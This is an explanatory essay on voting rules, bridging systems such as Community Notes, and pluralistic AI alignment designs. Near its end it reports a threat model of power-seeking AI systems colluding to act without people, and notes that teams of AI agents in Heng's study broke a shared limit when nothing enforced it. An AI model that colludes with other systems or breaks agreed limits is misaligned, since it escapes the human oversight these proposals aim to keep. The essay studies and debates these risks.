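In a hypothetical example, the hospital network wants a charter of ten principles and asks 100 residents which proposals they approve of. The residents form groups of 60, 30 and 10. Each group approves at least ten proposals, none of which the other groups approve. If the network takes the proposals with the most approvals, all ten come from the largest group, and the charter includes nothing the other 40 residents approved.

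*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) set a minimum standard for such cases. If n people choose k options, any n/k of them who agree on an option should be able to claim one. A result provides *justified representation* if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same option, at least one person approves a winning option. Here n/k is 10, so each of the three groups must get at least one principle. A charter with eight principles from the largest group and one from each of the others would meet the standard.

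*Extended justified representation* also protects claims to more than one option. Let Aᵢ be the options that person i approves, and W the winning set. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, and every group X:

if |X| ≥ ℓn/k and the members of X all approve at least ℓ of the same options, then |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ ℓ for some i in X

The group of 60 can claim six principles, the group of 30 three and the group of 10 one. These claims add up to ten, so only a division of 6, 3 and 1 passes. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) notes that any result meeting the extended standard also meets the basic one.

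In 1895, the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed a voting rule that produces this division. Each resident gives a charter 1 point for the first principle in it that they approve, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and the charter with the most points wins. The table shows how many points a charter gains from each further principle that a group approves.

| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
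|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 30 people | 30 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 people | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Exactly ten of these numbers are 10 or more: six for the largest group, three for the next and one for the smallest.

Nobody has to decide in advance who belongs to which group, because any set of people who approve the same things counts as a group. But a group must be large enough to get the guarantee, and nine residents with their own principle would be too few.

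The rule also rewards some dishonesty. Suppose all 100 residents approve of treating patients politely. That principle wins first and counts as the small group's share, so a principle of the group's own would add only 5 points, too few to make the list. But if the group's ten members pretend to dislike politeness, it wins anyway, and their own principle is worth 10 points again, enough to make the list.

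The basic standard also has a weakness when people approve principles out of politeness. Once everyone approves one winning principle, every group counts as represented, and the other nine places can all go to the largest group. The extended standard prevents this for the group of 30 but not for the group of 10, because the smaller group has only one claim and a bland principle can satisfy it.

Proportional selection otherwise respects disagreement well, since a charter can contain principles that most residents reject. But the charter may then include both a rule that the sickest patient comes first and a rule that the longest-waiting patient does, so the nurse can't use it to decide what to do about P, Q and R. If there is only one place to fill, n/k is the whole electorate, and the guarantee protects a group only if it includes everybody.

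### Writing the options as well

In many consultations, nobody has a finished list of principles to vote on. *Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a language model (an AI system that produces text) to write statements based on people's own words and predict how each person would rate them. With 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

1. Find the statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, judging by the lowest rating among the 20.
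2. Assign that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

This guarantees that no 20 people have a good joint complaint. Suppose 20 people would all have rated some other statement at least 4 out of 5, but each rates their assigned statement below 4. When the first of them was set aside, all 20 were still available, so step 1 must have found a statement that a group of 20 people, including this person, rated 4 or more. This person was assigned that statement, which contradicts the assumption that they rated their assigned statement below 4.

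Each statement can represent only 20 people, so one bland statement can't represent everyone. But all five could still be bland if people rate statements by whether they agree with them. It's safer to ask people how fully a statement captures their view.

In the first trial, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people felt that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) described the method as the only one of its kind so far with provable guarantees of representation.

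The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings correctly, which no real model does. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves weaker guarantees for a model that is approximately right, and lets the organisers limit the total length of the statements. It tested the method on suggestions for improving a city and on reviews of medicines. These tests are weaker evidence than the first trial, where people could give their own answers, because they used opinions people had already written and a language model estimated how well the statements suited those people.

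Some groups need a single joint statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) presents a method that builds one a word or part of a word at a time, treating each addition as a small group decision. One version looks for wording that is as acceptable as possible to the person who likes it least.

### Multiplying agreement

*Bridging* means favouring options that people on different sides support. Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan's government has used, is a well-known example. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and estimates what share of each group agrees with a statement, adding one imaginary vote for and one against to avoid extreme estimates from a few votes. It then multiplies the groups' shares to get what Polis calls *group-informed consensus*.

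| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

A and B have nearly the same average, but B's product is twice as high. The last column shows the lowest agreement in any group, which *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses to rank responses instead. B ranks first by that measure, while C ranks first by the product because group 1's enthusiasm for C partly makes up for group 2's doubts.

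The share of a group that agrees can't be above 1, so a product of 0.36 guarantees that at least 36% of every group agrees. Large and small groups count equally, which protects minorities but also gives them something like a veto. In the charter example, every principle that only one group supports would score almost zero, and politeness would rank first.

The result also depends on the choice of groups. Suppose 90% of city residents and 20% of rural residents agree with one statement, and half of each agree with another. If the groups are city and rural residents, the first statement scores 0.18 and the second 0.25. If the groups are young and old, and each is half urban, the first scores 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, and beats the second. The 2023 paper describes forming groups from people's demographic characteristics or from their votes. Groups based on votes are harder for an organiser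 to rig, but a faction that votes together against everything could become its own group and lower every score.

### Community Notes

The largest bridging system decides what appears under posts on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate a note 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that predicts user u's rating of note n:

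r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is a general average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. The software calculates these positions from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint. In the core model, X displays the note if iₙ is above 0.40.

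As a simplified example, suppose μ is 0.2, nobody is unusually generous, and the raters form two camps at 1 and −1. Nine people in the first camp rate a note helpful, and one person in the second rates it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly when iₙ is 0.3 and fₙ is 0.5. That iₙ is too low for X to display the note, despite its 90% approval. A second note gets helpful ratings from eight out of ten people in each camp. Its fₙ is 0 and its iₙ is 0.6, so X displays it.

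Until February 2022, X used a simpler rule that required at least 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Under that rule, X would have displayed the first note but not the second.

If only one camp had rated a note, the ratings alone couldn't show whether its support came from quality or viewpoint. The software penalizes a large iₙ five times as heavily as a large fₙ, so if everyone in the first camp rated a note helpful and nobody else rated it, iₙ would be only about 0.13.

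*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared eight months under the old rule with seven months under the new one. Contributors' estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps. People apparently disagreed more often but less predictably. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 0.32 to 0.39, while a measure of how neatly these interactions split people into opposing sides fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

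Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Independent evaluators scored a sample of the later notes higher on average, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.155). Other causes are also possible, since the contributors and the news changed over the same months. The polarization results held when Bertani and colleagues looked only at people active in both periods, so a change in membership is a less likely explanation for those results.

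### What bridging leaves out

A bridging system can bridge only the divisions it can represent. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of about 2.3 million notes and gave each person and note two positions instead of one. The second position made predictions of unseen ratings about 6% more accurate, while a third added almost nothing.

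The first line seems to separate left from right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets, because notes on Covid and Ukraine lie furthest along it. This interpretation is less certain than the existence of a second line.

They then took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on the first line and kept those with at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the notes that also divided people least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. A two-line model wouldn't get the hidden notes published under the present rule, because their iₙ is low in both models, and some may simply be less helpful. The one-line model makes them look like notes that nobody likes much, although people at one end of the second line do like them.

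X also publishes notes on some subjects far more often than on others. It published 27.2% of notes about scams, compared with 7.4% about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. The words that most distinguished published notes near the political centre included "scam" and "giveaway". Notes on some subjects may be worse than on others, but a rule that requires opponents to agree would also be likely to produce this pattern. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the system works in different languages, warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that can be verified as true or false.

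So bridging does select for agreement that comes easily, and how much this matters depends on what happens when groups don't agree. X can leave a post without a note, although some falsehoods then go uncorrected. But the nurse has to fill the bed, and if each board approves only of its own choice among P, Q and R, all three choices tie with a product of zero.

### Faking a consensus

A bridging system is harder to flood with votes than a majority rule, because votes from one side count for less. But someone who controls several accounts can make them look like opponents. Selvam and colleagues describe two steps:

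1. Each account rates old notes in the way a person with some chosen viewpoint would, until the software places it at that point on the line.
2. The accounts, which now seem to disagree with one another, all rate the same new note helpful.

In a simulation, 100 false accounts rated 100 notes each and spread themselves across most of the range of viewpoints. They could then push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. Even a "not helpful" rating sometimes raised a note's score. The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes, tested only the core formula, and they report that X has since added defences against the attack.

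Hiding a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), once coordinated raters made up about 20% of all raters, they could suppress every helpful note with a particular slant without affecting other notes.

People have tried this. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that had corrected one of the channel's claims. The note had earned a "helpful" rating, which it lost after about a day. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

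### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that both averaging and bridging look for the middle of current opinion, and so miss what people might learn from each other. They also think many conflicts are between slogans, and that the values underneath often apply in different situations. Their alternative is a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. They build it in four steps:

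1. A chatbot asks each person how an AI system should answer a difficult question. If the person replies with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to.
2. It turns the answers into a *values card*, which lists what someone with that value looks for. A card about curiosity, for example, includes "signs of genuine curiosity in the user".
3. A language model writes short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second in that context.
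4. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, scores the values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself scores highly.

In step 3, "wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. For instance, participants agreed that someone trying to motivate a child could become wiser by moving from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity, since both aim at a sense of achievement. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family life, because those are different goods.

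The trial involved 500 people, representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. They chose among three questions for the chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and one about the weapons used in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

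Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged another value wiser. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process also scored higher on every relevant survey question than two Polis consultations with 300 people each. These figures are impressive for such divisive subjects, but they measure how people felt about the process, not whether they would like a chatbot that followed the graph. Fifteen minutes of attentive questions may also leave people more satisfied than a list of statements does, regardless of how their answers are used.

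The method can give weight to relevant experience without sorting people into groups. The value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank scores but fell slightly in a simple vote count. But each arrow depends on a majority, and the method doesn't guarantee a place for a minority with a very different outlook.

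One published interview shows how disagreement can be lost when a chatbot turns a participant's views into a values card. The participant began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot summarized her value as helping users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion, and accepted the card only for conversations with fellow Christians. The chatbot had reassured her that the card was about her own values and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, although the exercise was meant to build a shared graph. The value recorded on the card was more tolerant than her own view. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the graph's harmony comes from the chatbot's interviewing.

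The language model also has influence, because it writes its stories to make each change look like growth. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They found that participants who started with ideological answers felt as well represented as the rest, but they didn't test the process against anyone trying to cheat. Someone who controlled many accounts could presumably invent a value and then vote for it.

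They also say the method can't resolve cycles. If most people thought need a wiser basis than expected benefit, expected benefit wiser than waiting time, and waiting time wiser than need, PageRank would give all three the same score. The researchers suggest letting people use different models in such cases, or choosing between the values another way, such as by a vote.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others extend this approach from AI systems to institutions such as markets and democracies. They think these institutions should respond to people's values as well as to purchases and votes. The paper is more a research programme than a test, so it remains unclear whether a moral graph would remain coherent among people who have less in common than 500 Americans.

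### Trading across issues

Groups can sometimes make a trade without finding anything they agree on, because they care about different things. The philosopher Toby Ord described such trades in *Moral Trade* (2015). One person might care most about animals and another about global poverty. If the first gives to a poverty charity in return for the second giving up meat, both can think the world is better for it, although neither has changed their values.

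Trade can also help when groups face two or more decisions that nobody can split. Suppose two groups disagree about whether the hospital should keep its chapel and whether its canteen should serve meat.

| Group | Value of winning on the chapel | Value of winning on the canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Believers (keep the chapel, serve meat) | 10 | 2 |
| Vegetarians (close the chapel, serve no meat) | 2 | 10 |

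If the hospital tosses a coin for each decision, each group can expect 5 + 1 = 6. If the believers keep the chapel and the vegetarians get their menu, each group gets 10. The gain comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If both groups valued each decision at 6, the coin tosses and the trade would both give each group 6.

A trade makes each party better off by its own standards, and it doesn't favour bland options. But it assumes that somebody can speak for each group, and it leaves out anyone who isn't part of the negotiation, such as a patient who wants both a chapel and a vegetarian lunch. Each party also has to trust that the other will keep the bargain and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. The believers, for example, could pretend to love meat so that they have something to give up. Worse, people might take up a harmful practice so that others will offer them something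 to stop.

Some people will refuse to trade because they think a principle isn't theirs to give up. Groups that are willing to trade can do so only if their priorities differ. The three boards could trade if board 1 cared most about emergencies and board 3 about routine operations, where people can wait for years. If each board cares most about who gets this particular bed, they have nothing to trade.

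## How have these ideas been applied to AI systems?

Suppose the three hospital boards all use the same AI model to draft advice for their staff. The company that trained the model has already influenced how it weighs a patient's need against how long they have waited. The boards could therefore get similar advice without agreeing on anything.

Developers commonly train AI models by asking people to judge sample answers and combining the judgments into a single signal. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn that a "values chokepoint" arises when one institution builds its values into a model before anyone can adapt it. More than a billion people use AI systems directly each month, so one company's decision about how a model should discuss marriage or euthanasia affects many communities that disagree about both.

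Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that the usual ways of training a model to follow instructions made it worse at reflecting the range of opinion in a population and at adapting to one person's judgments. Developers can't just skip this training, because the models that hadn't had it were bad at following instructions.

### What counts as appropriate

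*Alignment* usually means getting an AI system to act on human intentions or values. Leibo and colleagues, who doubt that ideal reasoners would converge, prefer to ask how people with different values can live together and how an AI system should behave among them. Their answer relies on a theory of *appropriateness* from an earlier paper. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, build it from smaller parts:

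1. A *convention* is behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before.
2. A *sanction* is anything people say or do to convey approval or disapproval, such as a smile or a fine.
3. A *norm* exists when people conventionally encourage some behaviour, or discourage its opposite, even among strangers.
4. Norms tell people what is appropriate in a particular setting.

Some norms are explicit, like laws. Others, such as how close to stand to a stranger, are hard to put into words. Norms can be arbitrary, they change over time, and people mostly follow them without thinking.

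On this account, the members of a society don't need a common goal. Rival parties in a legislature can pass laws because they all follow its procedures, which is an example of practical coherence.

An AI system fails when its behaviour doesn't suit the setting. A mildly rude joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a company's technical support. Models often receive only the text that someone types, so designers choose bland behaviour that will offend nobody anywhere. Leibo and colleagues think a more capable model would have the same problem if it had to serve every setting at once. They recommend four principles:

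- *Contextual grounding*: the system should have information about where it is, who is using it and what the local customs are. The hospital's assistant would need to know which board's rules apply. This requires personal data, so they also want strong privacy protections.
- *Community customization*: communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets. Board 1 could have its assistant put need first.
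- *Continual adaptation*: the system should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval after its initial training.
- *Polycentric governance*: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each decide some matters.

Leibo and colleagues propose these as design principles and don't test a system that follows them. Continual adaptation is also open to abuse, because an organised group can influence a system that learns from approval by approving of the wrong things. Leibo and colleagues reply that feedback should come through decentralized channels that get stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. The goal is clearer than the method, and it will probably be hard to reach, since false accounts can fool a bridging system.

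### Layers, profiles and local spirits

Laukkonen and colleagues propose a more detailed arrangement. They want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but argue that no central body knows enough about people's lives to define flourishing for everyone. Their scheme divides decisions roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Several developers, under varied influences | General abilities and starting values |
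| Middleware, the software between model and user | Platforms and their councils | How strict or blunt the AI is on that platform |
| Community "wrappers" | Local groups and professional bodies | Local norms |
| Personal settings | Users | Which wrapper to use |
| Oversight | Governments and the private regulators they license | Broad goals, and whether companies meet them |

A group that dislikes a wrapper can leave, or it can copy the wrapper and change the copy, which programmers call *forking*. Charities and companies could also sell wrappers, such as one a parent might buy for homeschooling.

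Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, gives individual users more control. Communities write *value profiles* that a computer can read. One might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. Users activate different profiles in different settings, perhaps a scientific one for news and a family-friendly one for a group chat. Fixed "meta-rules" on matters such as human rights and the protection of minors apply throughout.

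When two people in the same chat have activated conflicting profiles, the platform applies a rule it chose in advance. Profiles therefore work well for things each person can have separately, like a news feed. For a shared decision, such as who gets a bed, the outcome depends mostly on the platform's rule.

Other researchers combine models. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines *pluralistic alignment* as the capacity to represent and navigate several value systems that may conflict. Sorensen and colleagues had distinguished three versions in 2024. If someone asked such a model who should get the hospital bed, the versions would work like this:

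- Under *Overton pluralism*, it would present every reasonable answer, including all three boards' rulings.
- Under *steerable pluralism*, it would answer from whichever perspective the user or the hospital had chosen.
- Under *distributional pluralism*, it would give each answer as often as people in some population do. If 60% of residents put need first, so would 60% of the model's answers, and a nurse who followed them would in effect be running a weighted lottery.

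Shangbin Feng and colleagues built a system for all three kinds of pluralism in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). A large general model works with a pool of small models, each trained on text from one community. For the Overton version, the small models comment on a question and the large model summarizes their comments. For the steerable version, the large model picks the comment that best fits the chosen perspective. For the distributional version, it combines the answers it gives in response to each comment. Developers can add a community without retraining the large model, but they need enough text to represent it. Someone who belongs to several communities may not fit any of the small models.

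Srewa and colleagues (2025) later used federated learning, in which groups jointly train a model without pooling their raw data. This protects people's privacy but doesn't by itself give them a say in how the model is used.

The most decentralized proposal is the "6-Pack of Care", by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford. They imagine many small AI systems called *kami*, after Japanese spirits that belong to particular places. The Living Library's *Civic AI* describes them as systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. The University of Oxford podcast *6-Pack of Care* lists the six principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. The University of Oxford's project page, *Civic AI*, includes "enoughness" under symbiosis, in contrast to systems that always pursue more of something.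 A hospital might have one kami for its waiting list and another for visitors' questions, and neither would have a reason to expand into the other's work.

### Tested systems and untested schemes

Feng and colleagues report that their system made several large models more pluralistic on a range of test datasets. One of Sorensen's methods infers a short written description of a person's values from judgments the person has already made. These descriptions kept more than 70% of the information in the original judgments that was useful for predicting new ones. Sorensen also used the descriptions to sort people into groups, and these groups predicted people's judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. This is a reason to doubt designs that treat everyone of a certain age or nationality as one community.

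Sorensen then used more than 40 datasets to develop a training method called Spectrum Tuning. It made models both better at following instructions and more pluralistic, so the two aims don't have to conflict. But all these tests measure how well a model represents or predicts people's views. Even if a model predicted a community's views perfectly, the company could still decide what to do with them.

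Laukkonen and colleagues describe one of two trials that gave the public some influence over a model's rules. The Collective Intelligence Project, working with the AI company Anthropic, asked a demographically representative group of about 1,000 people to draft principles using Polis. The resulting model showed less bias on several social measures and did equally well on standard benchmarks. The trial made the model's rules more democratic, but the same rules still applied to every community.

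OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some parts where the public disagreed, but rejected some proposals as too risky, including ones about custom political content and erotica. These refusals may have been sensible, but they show that the public was advising the company, which still made the final decisions.

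There is less direct evidence for the kami. In a speech, Tang (2026) described a deliberation in which Taiwanese citizens discussed online scams. Some 85% endorsed the core of a package of recommendations, and the rest said they could live with it. Scam advertisements that impersonated people fell by 94% within a year. The figures are Tang's own, but if they are right, this is an impressive example of people accepting a rule they think is second best. Without a comparison, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the deliberation. The deliberation also tested a way of making policy, not a network of kami.

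Nobody has tested the whole scheme in *Positive Alignment*, and Mayer offers scenarios but no experiment. Companies may also have little reason to try such schemes. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the major AI companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them, and they have no strong incentive to give up control of their models.

### Who chose the choosers?

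In a talk called *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many pluralist projects have no theory of pluralism behind them. Their developers have to make at least four choices:

1. What counts as a value? It could be a broad aim like helpfulness or a detailed principle.
2. Whose values count?
3. How will the developers measure them?
4. How will they combine them and settle conflicts?

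Each choice also needs a justification, which Kasirzadeh finds developers mostly leave implicit. Even five options for each of the four choices would allow 625 versions of a "pluralistic" model, and a developer who picked one without saying why could present it as the public's view. She warns of "pluralistic washings" and, in the abstract of her 2024 paper, *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, calls recent efforts "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect".

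This seems right about the trial with 1,000 people. It was much more open than a meeting of engineers, but someone still decided that a representative sample should speak for everybody. People obey courts without agreeing on why they should, but they have no similar habit of accepting an AI company's survey, so developers have more to justify, at least for now. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open who has the standing to define flourishing.

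### Different worlds on one form

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that pluralist methods often force different ways of seeing the world into one set of categories, which Mushkani calls *ontological flattening*. Even a fair survey can therefore ask the wrong questions. Mushkani illustrates the problem with three projects about cities.

In one project, 30 community organisations spent two years helping to train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The project then collected 37,710 pairwise comparisons of 13,462 images. Training used the majority's choice between the two images in each pair. People favoured the trained model over the original more often than not, but many comparisons were neutral.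 A neutral answer could mean that two designs were equally good, that one was safer and the other more welcoming, or that nobody could tell from a picture, and a simple preference for one image can't record these differences.

In the second project, 12 people rated 60 locations, and a model used their ratings to estimate how inclusive the streets looked in about 45,000 images. Participants had linked inclusivity partly to acceptance and belonging, which a photograph can't show well.

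The third compared seven models' descriptions of 100 urban scenes with those of 12 people. The models' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. But on some of the 30 questions, the people disagreed with each other more than they would have by chance. A low score on those questions doesn't show that the model was wrong, because there was no agreed answer to match.

Mushkani accepts that every form, map and law simplifies, and objects only when a contested idea becomes a fixed category, the disagreement disappears from the record and the people affected can't get the category changed. Mushkani would give these people a right to challenge the categories as well as the results. The distinction is convincing, but the evidence is limited. All three projects are Mushkani's own, and nobody has shown that the proposed audit leads to better decisions. The audit could also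 require a lot of unpaid work from the communities it is meant to help.

A similar problem arises when people mean different things by the same word. Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries about values that appear in most AI ethics guidelines. Several understood privacy as something that families or communities hold jointly, while privacy laws usually protect individuals. Fairness often meant having access to a system at all, and transparency meant being able to trust and question it. One expert described farmers who became uncomfortable about sharing their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted rain.

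The interviews show that two groups can endorse "privacy" and want opposite things, though fourteen people, recruited partly by convenience, can't represent ten countries. If a patient's brother asks the hospital's assistant for a diagnosis, one group would want it to refuse, while the other might think refusing insults the family. The fixed meta-rules in Mayer's design include existing data protection law, so they may settle the dispute in favour of the first group.

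### Whose community is it?

Customization can also help people who already have power over others. The 2024 theory of appropriateness acknowledges that norms can stabilize bad behaviour. If the elders of a strict community write the wrapper for its AI system, a girl's study assistant might respond to her questions about university only by telling her that she belongs at home.

Mayer recognizes that some members may dominate a community, and would let individuals choose their own profiles and let dissenting subgroups fork. These options could work well for an adult with a private phone. They do much less for a child whose parents chose the homeschooling package, because the child is the user but the parents are the customers. Forking also has the same weakness as the right to leave.

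A common rule could require every system, however it is customized, to tell a child how to get help with abuse. Some communities would see this as outside interference, but concealing help from a child in danger is hard to defend as respect for pluralism. Mushkani also accepts limits on pluralism and would exclude views that deny other people equal standing or enable targeted harm.

### Would ten systems be safer than one?

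Having many centres protects against some failures and makes others more likely. Suppose each of ten equally large companies has an independent 2% chance in a given year of releasing a model that gives terrible marriage advice. If one company served everyone, there would be a 2% chance that everyone got the bad advice. With ten, the average number of people affected is the same, but it's almost impossible for everyone to get bad advice at once, and people can compare models and switch.

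If the failure is instead a model that helps someone start an epidemic, one such model is enough to cause the harm. The chance that at least one of the ten companies releases one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single company that takes the same care. Competition could make this worse if careful companies lose customers. Variety doesn't solve this problem, although a single company would bring other dangers, including its power over everyone else.

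Tang's critics make a further argument about systems much more capable than people:

1. Unless every system and all its successors have firm limits, some will pursue open-ended goals.
2. Systems that seek power will tend to end up with more of it.
3. Powerful systems could bargain with each other and act together, leaving people out.
4. So many systems could become as dangerous as one.

Leibo and colleagues accept that some systems may seek power. They think the main danger is that one system, or a close coalition of systems and people, gains too much power, so they want institutions that monitor and punish attempts to do so. Tang would give each kami a narrow purpose and limit its budget and speed. A third reply is that AI systems might benefit so much from working with a wider network that they would follow its rules to keep their access.

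The third reply fails if a group of systems can do better on its own, and the second depends on enforcement. Heng's teams of AI agents broke a shared limit when nothing enforced it. A community that can switch off its own kami still can't make a distant company limit a dangerous model, so even the most local design needs some rule that applies to everyone.

### Who sets the floor?

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests keeping that rule narrow by reserving global coordination for preventing catastrophic concentrations of power and letting societies experiment with the rest. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly think that some central control is compatible with safety but not with flourishing. The designs differ in who would be in charge of the shared minimum rules.

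| Design | Who sets the floor | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | The base model's provider, which keeps the basic safety guardrails | Mainly the provider, with regulators sharing some authority |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Developers, and governments that set broad goals | Developers and governments |
| Mayer | A broad democratic process, drawing on human rights and existing law | Unclear, since the meta-rules are "non-negotiable" |
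| *Modular Pluralism* | In effect, whoever trains the large model | The same developer |
| Kami | Each community, for its own systems | The same community, but not for anyone else's |

The first two arrangements are the closest to present practice, but they have a technical weakness. Laukkonen and colleagues expect most experiments with local values to use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain. A floor is hardest to enforce on these models, because someone who can retrain a model to follow local customs may also be able to remove its guardrails.

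Giving governments control of the common layer creates a different problem, because they can use it to impose a whole set of values as well as a minimum. Chinese law, for example, already requires generative AI to follow the "core socialist values" that the Communist Party sets. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes that developers test for safety, the organisations that use AI monitor it locally, regulators handle standards and liability, and the public criticize and apply pressure. This avoids relying on one fragile layer, though it gives the public less power than a vote or a veto would.

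People can also disagree about the floor itself. Leibo and colleagues point out that even "prevent human extinction" requires value judgments once someone has to decide what to give up for it. One country might accept a two-year delay to a medical model, while another might not. Some groups would also be tempted to benefit from the safety without contributing to it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) concludes that societies should expect to keep managing misalignment because they can't solve it permanently.

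Communities seem to disagree least about a short list of dangers. Nearly every community has its own reason for not wanting strangers to get help making a pathogen, so a rule against giving that help could belong to a shared core even if the communities share no theory that justifies it. Agreement becomes harder as the list grows to include hate speech, children's education or the meaning of privacy.

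For those harder cases, Mushkani's procedure is the most useful of the proposals. Whoever draws a boundary should say which view it excludes and why, identify who made the decision, record dissent where that is safe, and offer an appeal. The appeal would have to go to someone who can change the rule. At present, a community that objects to a company's limits can answer the company's surveys, lobby a government or switch to another model. Switching wouldn't help if every company had to apply the same floor.
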